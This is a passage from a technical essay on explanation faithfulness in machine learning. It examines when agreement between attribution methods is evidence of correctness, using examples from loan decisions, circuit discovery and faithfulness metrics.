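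Related methods can also share a blind spot. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) argues that gradient-based methods generally fail to capture conflicts between features. Suppose that a lender's limit is income minus debts, but never less than zero. For an applicant with an income of 1 and debts of 2, the limit is 0, and a slight change in either amount leaves it there. The attributions are:

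| Method | Income | Debts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, baseline of zero | +½ | −½ |

The first three methods agree that neither the income nor the debts contributed. The Shapley value includes the case where the debts are absent and the limit would be 1, so it shows that the debts cancelled the effect of the income.

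### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Agreement can also be a goal of training. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained small neural networks to make accurate predictions and, at the same time, to have similar explanations from two methods. The quantity that training minimises is, in effect,

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\left[\mu\,\rho_S + (1-\mu)\,\rho_P\right]$$

*L*_task measures prediction errors, and *ρ_S* and *ρ_P* are the Spearman and Pearson correlations between the two explanations. The weight *λ* sets how much agreement counts, and *μ* sets the balance between the two correlations. (The paper's formula has a plus sign before *λ*, which would reward disagreement if applied literally.) The Spearman correlation uses ranks, which change in jumps and are unsuitable for gradient-based training, so the researchers used a smooth approximation.

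They trained models to make the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients agree on three tabular datasets with six or seven features. With *λ* = 0.5, pairwise rank agreement (50% by chance) between these two methods on new housing data rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, rose from 56% to 79%.

The cost in accuracy was small at the setting they used for most experiments:

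| Dataset | Ordinary network | Trained for agreement | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 79.1% | 79.0% | 74.4% |
| California housing | 84.9% | 83.2% | 81.5% |
| Electricity | 81.3% | 80.1% | 73.3% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues accept a loss of accuracy if the network still outperforms a linear model, which is easier to explain. The network did not meet this standard on the housing data when they trained it on Pearson correlation alone with *λ* = 0.5, which lowered its accuracy to 80.3%.

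The researchers also tested whether the explanations agreed only because they had become uninformative. They added as many random features as there were real ones and counted how often a random feature appeared in an explanation's top five. Training for agreement reduced this from 11.8% to 9.1% of explanations for LIME on the electricity data, and from 43.1% to 0.1% for SmoothGrad on the bank data. A random ranking would have at least one random feature in its top five more than 98% of the time. The researchers concluded that the training had not corrupted the explanations.

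The results were not all good, since the figure for SHAP on the housing data rose from 8.7% to 20.4%. The test is also easy. It shows that the methods usually recognise features the network has no reason to use, but two methods could pass it and still make the same mistake about which real feature matters most.

As *λ* increased, the networks' outputs became closer to those of a linear model, which could make the networks easier to explain. But when Schwarzschild and colleagues then made other networks more linear by penalising large weights, agreement hardly improved. One likely reason is that sensitivity and contribution differ even on a linear model such as the loan formula.

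They defend the method on practical grounds, arguing that agreement makes the choice of explanation method matter less, so a bank can't change the reason it gives for a refusal simply by switching software. They don't claim that agreement in itself makes a network more interpretable. The method benefits applicants, but it makes agreement weaker evidence that the reason is right.

The loss of evidence follows from the same arithmetic as before. Suppose that two methods agree on the top feature in 90% of cases when the first method's answer is right and 30% of cases when it is wrong. Agreement then triples the odds that the answer is right. If training raises the two rates to 95% and 80%, agreement multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. The training may also have made the explanations more accurate, but their agreement is now only weak evidence of that.

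### Agreement on a different question

Methods can agree, and be right, while the user draws a false conclusion. Suppose that a hospital weighs patients in their wheelchairs. The scale reading *x*₁ is the patient's weight *z* plus the chair's weight *n*, and a second input *x*₂ is the chair's weight alone:

$$x_1 = z + n, \qquad x_2 = n, \qquad f = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

The model *f* gives the patient's weight exactly. In one example, a patient of average weight, 70 kg, sits in a 25 kg chair, while the average chair weighs 15 kg. Compared with the average case, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the interventional Shapley value all give a contribution of +10 for the scale reading and −10 for the chair. The plain gradient is 1 for the reading and −1 for the chair, so it also makes the two inputs equally important, with opposite signs.

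All the methods correctly show that the model uses the chair's weight. But the chair's weight alone doesn't help predict the patient's, so a reader would be wrong to conclude that patients in heavy chairs tend to be lighter. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. It improves predictions by removing noise from another input.

The observational Shapley value takes correlations between inputs into account, but it still credits the chair, because the chair's weight is informative once the reading is known. If weights are normally distributed with standard deviations of 12 kg for patients and 6 kg for chairs, the chair gets −4 and the reading gets +4. Adding further attribution methods would only confirm that the model uses the chair. Finding out whether chair weight and patient weight are related requires correlating the two in the data, without the model.

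### Scoring a method by its similarity to SHAP

Some researchers treat one explanation method as a reference and score others by how closely they match it. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, describes this practice in its online catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations. SHAP is a common reference because of its theoretical grounding, and some studies of heatmaps use occlusion. Other studies compare several methods without a single reference and treat high similarity as a sign that the methods are converging on a reliable explanation. The catalogue also cites a warning from Kumar and colleagues (2020) that validating one method with another may spread the biases and assumptions they share.

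Judging a new method by its agreement with a reference makes sense when the reference is the quantity the method is supposed to estimate. If a program is a faster way to approximate Shapley values, its distance from the exact values is its error. Both calculations need the same baseline and the same rule for missing features, and the model has to be small enough for an exact calculation.

The score is misleading when the methods measure different things. In the earlier example of *x*³ + 2*y*, the Shapley values with a baseline of zero are 1 for *x* and 4 for *y*. The gradient is (3, 2), which ranks *x* above *y*, so the rank correlation is −1, the lowest possible, even though the gradient measures sensitivity exactly.

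Noise in the reference can also make a less accurate method score higher than an exact one. Suppose that two independent runs of SHAP have a correlation of 0.81 because each uses too few samples. A method that gave the exact Shapley values would then have an expected correlation of only about 0.9 (the square root of 0.81) with either run. A program that reused one run's random samples could match that run perfectly, including its errors.

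### Low agreement with similar faithfulness scores

Explanation methods can disagree strongly and still describe a model about equally well, which suggests that agreement is not a good guide to faithfulness. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) found such a case. They asked ChatGPT to classify 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and to score the importance of every word, then compared its scores with those from occlusion and LIME.

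Changing a language model's instructions can change how it behaves, so the researchers ran occlusion and LIME with the same instructions that produced ChatGPT's own explanations. In one test of faithfulness, they removed the words each explanation ranked highest and measured the drop in the model's stated confidence. When ChatGPT gave its prediction first, the average drop was 0.20 for occlusion, 0.27 for LIME and 0.27 for its own explanations. No method was clearly best across five such tests, yet every pair of methods had low agreement.

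One possible reason is redundancy. In a review that calls a film "superb, moving and funny", three explanations could each highlight a different word and describe the evidence equally well. Huang and colleagues suggest two others. Their tests may have been too weak to separate good explanations from bad ones, or all three methods may have been mediocre compared with a better explanation that nobody tried.

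The researchers found evidence that the tests were weak. ChatGPT gave its confidence in round numbers such as 0.8, which often didn't change when a word was removed. When it explained before predicting, removing a word made no difference for 82.6% of words, so occlusion gave a non-zero score to only about three words in a typical 18-word sentence. ChatGPT's own explanations used fewer than three distinct values per sentence on average. Both methods therefore produced many ties, which may also have lowered their measured agreement. The study shows that explanations can disagree and still get similar faithfulness scores, but it doesn't establish that they were equally faithful.

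### Overlapping circuits

Researchers can test circuits inside language models more directly, by running a circuit and checking whether it reproduces the model's behaviour. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, did this with GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 32,491 connections between its components. They compared two fast ways to estimate each connection's importance. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the gradient at the original input, while EAP-IG averages gradients along a path, as Integrated Gradients does.

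EAP and EAP-IG both try to approximate activation patching, a slow method that changes one connection at a time. Across all connections, EAP's ranking matched activation patching's more closely than EAP-IG's did, as measured by Kendall's correlation. But EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks, and often much more faithful. Most connections hardly matter, so their order largely determined the correlation but didn't affect the circuits. Among roughly the top 50 connections, EAP-IG's list overlapped more with activation patching's than EAP's did.

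A single missing connection can also make a large difference. On a task that requires a verb to agree with its subject, EAP's circuits did not reproduce the model's behaviour at all until they had 1,000 connections. EAP had missed one essential connection near the input, which the other methods scored highly. Earlier work had found that EAP's circuits contained most of the components researchers had identified by hand, which seemed to be good evidence for the method. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which supports EAP, had found only a weak relationship between EAP's scores and the effects they approximate (*R*² = 0.27).

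Hanna and colleagues then tested whether the overlap between two tasks' circuits predicts how faithful one task's circuit is on the other task. They took a circuit for each of nine tasks, measured how much each pair overlapped, and ran each circuit on the other tasks. Overlap correlated with faithfulness at 0.86 when they compared components and 0.83 when they compared connections, so agreement was a useful guide to faithfulness.

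Overlap predicted faithfulness less well when it was moderate. For example, the circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category, such as "gems" for "diamonds", had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.20 on the category task.

No symmetric measure of similarity can account for such a difference. If a circuit of ten components lies entirely inside a circuit of 20, their overlap is 0.5 in both directions, even though only the small circuit lacks components that the other has. The category circuit was in fact much larger than the others. The same problem can arise with two explanations of one prediction, when one selects three words and the other selects the same three plus seven more.

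In the 2025 circuit competition, Mondorf and colleagues got better results by averaging their three gradient-based estimates than by requiring all three to agree. The estimates were closely related, so their agreement on a connection did not provide three independent pieces of evidence for it.

A faithfulness score can also share an assumption with the method it evaluates. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that EAP-IG can rank connections by their effect on the difference between the circuit's and the model's output probabilities, and that researchers commonly use the same difference to judge the finished circuit. A high score is then partly a result of optimising for that measure. An independent check would need a different measure or different inputs.

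### Agreement and users' trust

Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that agreement may give people more reason to trust explanations, but they did not test this with users. They leave open whether people would make better judgements about networks trained for agreement.

More trust would be an improvement only if the evidence justified it. In the opening example, a user who assumes the three methods are independent expects an answer they agree on to be wrong 7% of the time. If the methods share half their outcomes, such an answer is wrong 24% of the time.

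## Testing an agreed or merged explanation

Comparing explanations can't reveal an error they all share, so researchers also test the explanations on the model itself. They change the input or the training data and check whether the model responds as the explanation implies.

### Removing or keeping the marked features

In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two tests for rationales in text. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score after deleting the words in the rationale. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting all the other words. If *s*(*x*) is the score for the predicted class, *x^R* the input with only the rationale *R*, and *x*^(∖*R*) the input without it, then

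$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^R) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, since a low sufficiency value means that little of the score is lost. To test an attribution, one treats its top-k features as the rationale.

The two tests can rank explanations differently. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.9 to an input with three features, *a*, *b* and *c*. One method selects *a* as the rationale and another selects *c*.

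| Rationale | Score with it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| *c* | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Rationale *a* does better on sufficiency because it preserves most of the score by itself. It does worse on comprehensiveness because *b* and *c* together can almost replace it.

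Redundancy can make the conflict complete. In the earlier example, either guarantor's signature is enough to secure the loan, but removing one changes nothing because the other still secures it. If the bank instead requires both signatures, removing either one blocks the loan, but one alone is not enough.

Both tests also favour long rationales. The whole input would score perfectly because it contains all the information the model uses, so a fair comparison needs rationales of equal length. Tests that use the attribution values directly have a similar problem. If a test hides each word with a probability equal to its score, an explanation that gives ten words 0.5 each hides five words on average, while one that gives two words 0.9 and the rest 0 hides 1.8. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by adjusting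 the result for the expected loss of information.

Removing almost any feature may lower the score, so the tests also need a control. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) compared masking the input in order of importance with masking it in random order, for 30 series of sales data. The forecasts changed much faster when the most important inputs were masked first, and the difference was statistically significant in all five runs. But the size of this advantage varied between series by about as much as its average. If the advantage follows a bell curve with a standard deviation equal to its mean, random order does better for about one series in six. A good average therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular explanation is faithful.

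### Retraining without the features

ROAR (remove and retrain) trains a new model on damaged inputs, which avoids testing a model on inputs unlike its training data. As Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, the procedure makes a heatmap for every training image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels, and trains a network with the same structure and starting weights on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate, the heatmaps marked useful information. The test needs a lot of computing power, and it evaluates an explanation method over a whole dataset, not an individual explanation.

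Retraining also evaluates a different model from the one being explained. In the earlier income example, the model that used only the tax return was just as accurate after retraining without it, so a faithful explanation that gave the tax return all the credit would do badly on this test. The opposite error is possible with pictures, because a bird-shaped hole still shows that there was a bird. Retraining is therefore better for learning which information the data contain than for explaining one model's decision.

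### Models with known answers

Researchers can also build a model whose reasons are known in advance, such as the loan formula. For neural networks, they can plant a rule in the training data, as in the earlier test with pictures of two objects. They still have to check that the network learned the rule, for instance by changing the relevant object and seeing whether the answer changes.

Passing such a test doesn't guarantee success on a real model. Tomsett and colleagues tried generating pictures from rules so that they would know the correct heatmaps. This worked only with very simple models, and the results were a poor guide to how more complex ones behaved. Failing the test is more informative, because a method that can't explain a simple known model is hard to trust on a complicated one.

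Cases where the correct answer is known can also show whether agreement is informative. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) studied versions of a language model that report on their own decisions, some faithfully and some not. It scored how important the model's internal components were for the decision and for the report, and compared the two sets of scores. Their average similarity was 0.34 in the faithful versions and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones.

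The groups overlapped, with standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.10. If both follow bell curves, a randomly chosen faithful version has a higher similarity than a randomly chosen unfaithful one about 82% of the time. Agreement was clearly informative here, but relying on it alone would misclassify some versions.

### What each criterion measures

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that conflicts like the one between *a* and *c* are usually not measurement errors. In their analysis, a faithfulness criterion consists of a choice of altered inputs to compare with the original, a choice of what counts as a favourable response from the model, and a way to combine the results. They describe eight published criteria in these terms, including these five:

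| Criterion | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Only the rationale remains | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | The rationale is missing | The score falls | One comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | The top features are missing, in growing numbers | The score falls | Average |
| Insertion | The top features return to a blurred input, in growing numbers | The score is high | Average |
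| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features are missing | The drop matches the set's total attribution | Correlation |

They also construct an example with four features in which a different explanation scores best on each of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The model is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

They expect such conflicts because a rationale has no fixed meaning. If a bank gives "income and debt" as its rationale for refusing a loan, one reader may think that these two features were enough for the refusal, and another that the refusal depended on them. Both readers want an accurate statement about the model, but they need different tests. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that an explanation's purpose should determine the criterion.

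This conclusion depends partly on which criteria the framework includes. It covers only tests that run a fixed model on altered inputs and look at its scores. It leaves out retraining and the view that a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation. People who hold that view disagree about what faithfulness is, and knowing an explanation's purpose may not settle that disagreement.

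### The reasons in a credit notice

US lenders must send refused applicants a notice listing the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing these reasons. It groups related features into factors and compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

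Shanklin and colleagues see good reasons to choose a reference applicant who barely qualifies, because a notice should explain why the bank refused the loan instead of approving it and show applicants where they fell short. The official guidance includes a similar comparison among its examples. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this choice, but its illustration uses a strong applicant, with favourable values at the 75th percentile of each feature.

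The choice of comparison can change which reasons the notice gives. Suppose that in the earlier loan example the strong applicant earns £50,000, owes £5,000 and has been in the job for ten years. The refused applicant's seven years in the job contribute −9 points compared with that person, and would appear in a notice that lists three reasons. But they contribute +3 points compared with the average applicant, whose score of 38 is just enough for a loan.

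How to treat interactions between factors remains an open question. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the predicted risk by 4 (in log odds), but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value divides the 4 equally, 2 for each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the record of credit use contained a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

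Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would fail in the same way as occlusion did with the two guarantors. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, neither would count as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that handles both cases. They leave to future work how to choose the favourable response and how to combine results in this setting.

### How often criteria conflict

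Tomsett and colleagues compared criteria on a small image classifier, using heatmaps from four explanation methods and an edge detector. For one criterion, they removed pixels in order of importance and averaged the drop in the classifier's score. For another, they removed one pixel at a time and correlated the drops with the attributions. They concluded that the criteria measured different properties and that their scores could be unreliable for individual heatmaps. A method can therefore have the best average score without giving the best explanation of a particular image. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr et al. (2023) also found that criteria disagreed for models that classify tabular data.

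*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 explanation methods on models that process documents, and its results are more mixed. Sufficiency and four other criteria ranked the methods similarly. Infidelity and a criterion called monotonicity were unrelated to the rest because they hardly distinguished between the methods. Monotonicity is pass or fail, and most explanations failed, while infidelity gave almost every method the same score. Their lack of agreement with the other criteria therefore doesn't reflect a different idea of faithfulness.

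The agreement between the other five is not independent evidence either, because the perturbation-based tests all used the same replacement values for missing features. Occlusion ranked best overall for faithfulness, but it also works by putting those values into the input, so the tests may have favoured it.

Explanations with good scores still disagreed. On scanned documents, the three methods that Saifullah and colleagues considered strongest differed on which modality mattered. In attention-based explanations, up to 80% of the top features came from the image, whereas Integrated Gradients mostly selected text.

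Infidelity was more useful in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), which builds a predictor from each method's explanations and tests it on new data. Across 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, this test's ranking of four methods had an average correlation of 0.43 with the ranking by infidelity and 0.45 with the ranking by faithfulness correlation. These correlations are moderate, so the choice of test could still change which method ranks first.

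Tests of written explanations can conflict even more. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two faithfulness tests gave opposite results on 48% of explanations for a set of common-sense questions, averaged over four language models, which is close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

To decide which criterion to trust, *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes diagnosticity, the probability that a criterion prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

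$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here *u* is more faithful than *v*, and *u* ≻_*F* *v* means that criterion *F* ranks *u* higher. A coin toss would have a diagnosticity of 0.5. It is hard to know which explanation is more faithful. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the study used random explanations as the less faithful ones. Recognising a random explanation is easier than choosing between two reasonable ones, so a high diagnosticity may overstate how well a criterion handles the choices people face.

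### Unnatural inputs

The result of a removal test also depends on what replaces the removed features. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods with the deletion test, which replaces the most important pixels first. The ranking changed considerably with a different replacement.

They also proved that this happens with linear models, and the loan formula shows why. Setting the refused applicant's income, debt or years in the job to zero changes the score by 30, 28 or 21 points respectively, so income matters most by this test. Adding one unit to just one of these features changes the score by 1, 2 or 3 points respectively, so years in the job matters most by that test. In their proofs, replacing features with zeros favours methods that measure contribution, such as Integrated Gradients, and adding noise favours methods that measure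 sensitivity, such as SmoothGrad.

The insertion test starts from an image made only of replacement values and restores the most important pixels. It gave more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of its score came from images very unlike the training data. The rankings may have been stable because the test gave higher scores to methods that quickly made the image look normal again.

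None of the usual replacements removed information effectively while keeping the images natural. Picard and colleagues created a new replacement by searching for an image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. It balanced these two goals better, but it requires a separate search for each network.

To choose their replacements, Saifullah and colleagues replaced between 10% and 80% of the features at random and kept the replacement that reduced the model's performance least. They assumed that larger losses came from unnatural inputs. However, a replacement that leaves information behind also causes a smaller loss. A light blur, for example, might do well in this experiment and still leave a face recognisable. A safer approach is to run the faithfulness test with two very different replacements. If each replacement favours a different explanation, the test hasn't shown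 which explanation is more faithful.

### A procedure for testing whether agreement is informative

These tests can help a user check whether agreement between explanations is meaningful in a particular application. The following procedure is a proposal, and its comparison of high- and low-agreement cases is not an established test. For example, a bank might use several methods to find the three main reasons for each refusal.

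1. Fix the claim. The bank decides whether its notice means that the three features were enough for the refusal or that the refusal depended on them. It also specifies the reference applicant and the model. A merged explanation of several models still has to pass the test on the model that makes the decisions.
2. Choose methods that address this claim but rely on different assumptions, such as one that uses gradients and one that removes features. Closely related methods may share errors.
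3. Measure the agreement for each refusal and subtract the chance level. If there are ten features and two lists share two of their top three, feature agreement is 0.67, or 0.37 above chance.
4. Run a faithfulness test that played no part in choosing or merging the methods, on refusals that the bank has not used before. Compare the merged explanation with each single method and with random sets of three features. With ten features there are only 120 sets of three, so the bank can also find the best possible set.
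5. Compare the test results for refusals with high and low agreement, among predictions about which the model is equally confident.
6. Report the remaining disagreement together with the merged explanation.

Confidence matters in step 5 because a high score can drop further than a low one. In the invented results below, each number is the average drop in the score after removing the three selected features, minus the drop for random sets.

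| | High agreement | Low agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Confident predictions | 0.40 (80 cases) | 0.40 (20 cases) |
| Uncertain predictions | 0.10 (20 cases) | 0.10 (80 cases) |
| All predictions | 0.34 | 0.16 |

When the model's confidence is equal, explanations with high agreement are no better than the others. They look twice as good over all predictions because the methods agree more often when the model is confident, and the drop is larger for confident predictions whether or not the methods agree.

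The bank can also miss a real difference if the groups are small. If individual results have a standard deviation of 0.2, the bank needs about 250 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05.

| Result at equal confidence | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| High-agreement explanations do better | Agreement is informative for this claim, and the bank can send low-agreement cases to a person for review |
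| Both groups beat random sets by the same amount | The methods find relevant features, but their agreement is no reason for extra trust |
| Neither group beats random sets | The methods may share an error, or the replacement values may be unsuitable; a model with known answers can help to show which |
| High-agreement explanations do worse | The methods probably agree because of a shared error, such as a bad baseline |
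| High-agreement explanations do better on sufficiency only | Agreement supports "these features were enough" but not "the refusal depended on them" |

For the last step, the bank can state how many methods selected each feature and whether they gave it the same sign. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting disagreements between faithfulness tests as well. If all three methods select income and debt but only one selects years in the job, the bank's records should show that years in the job is a less certain reason, even if the merged list ranks it just behind the other two.
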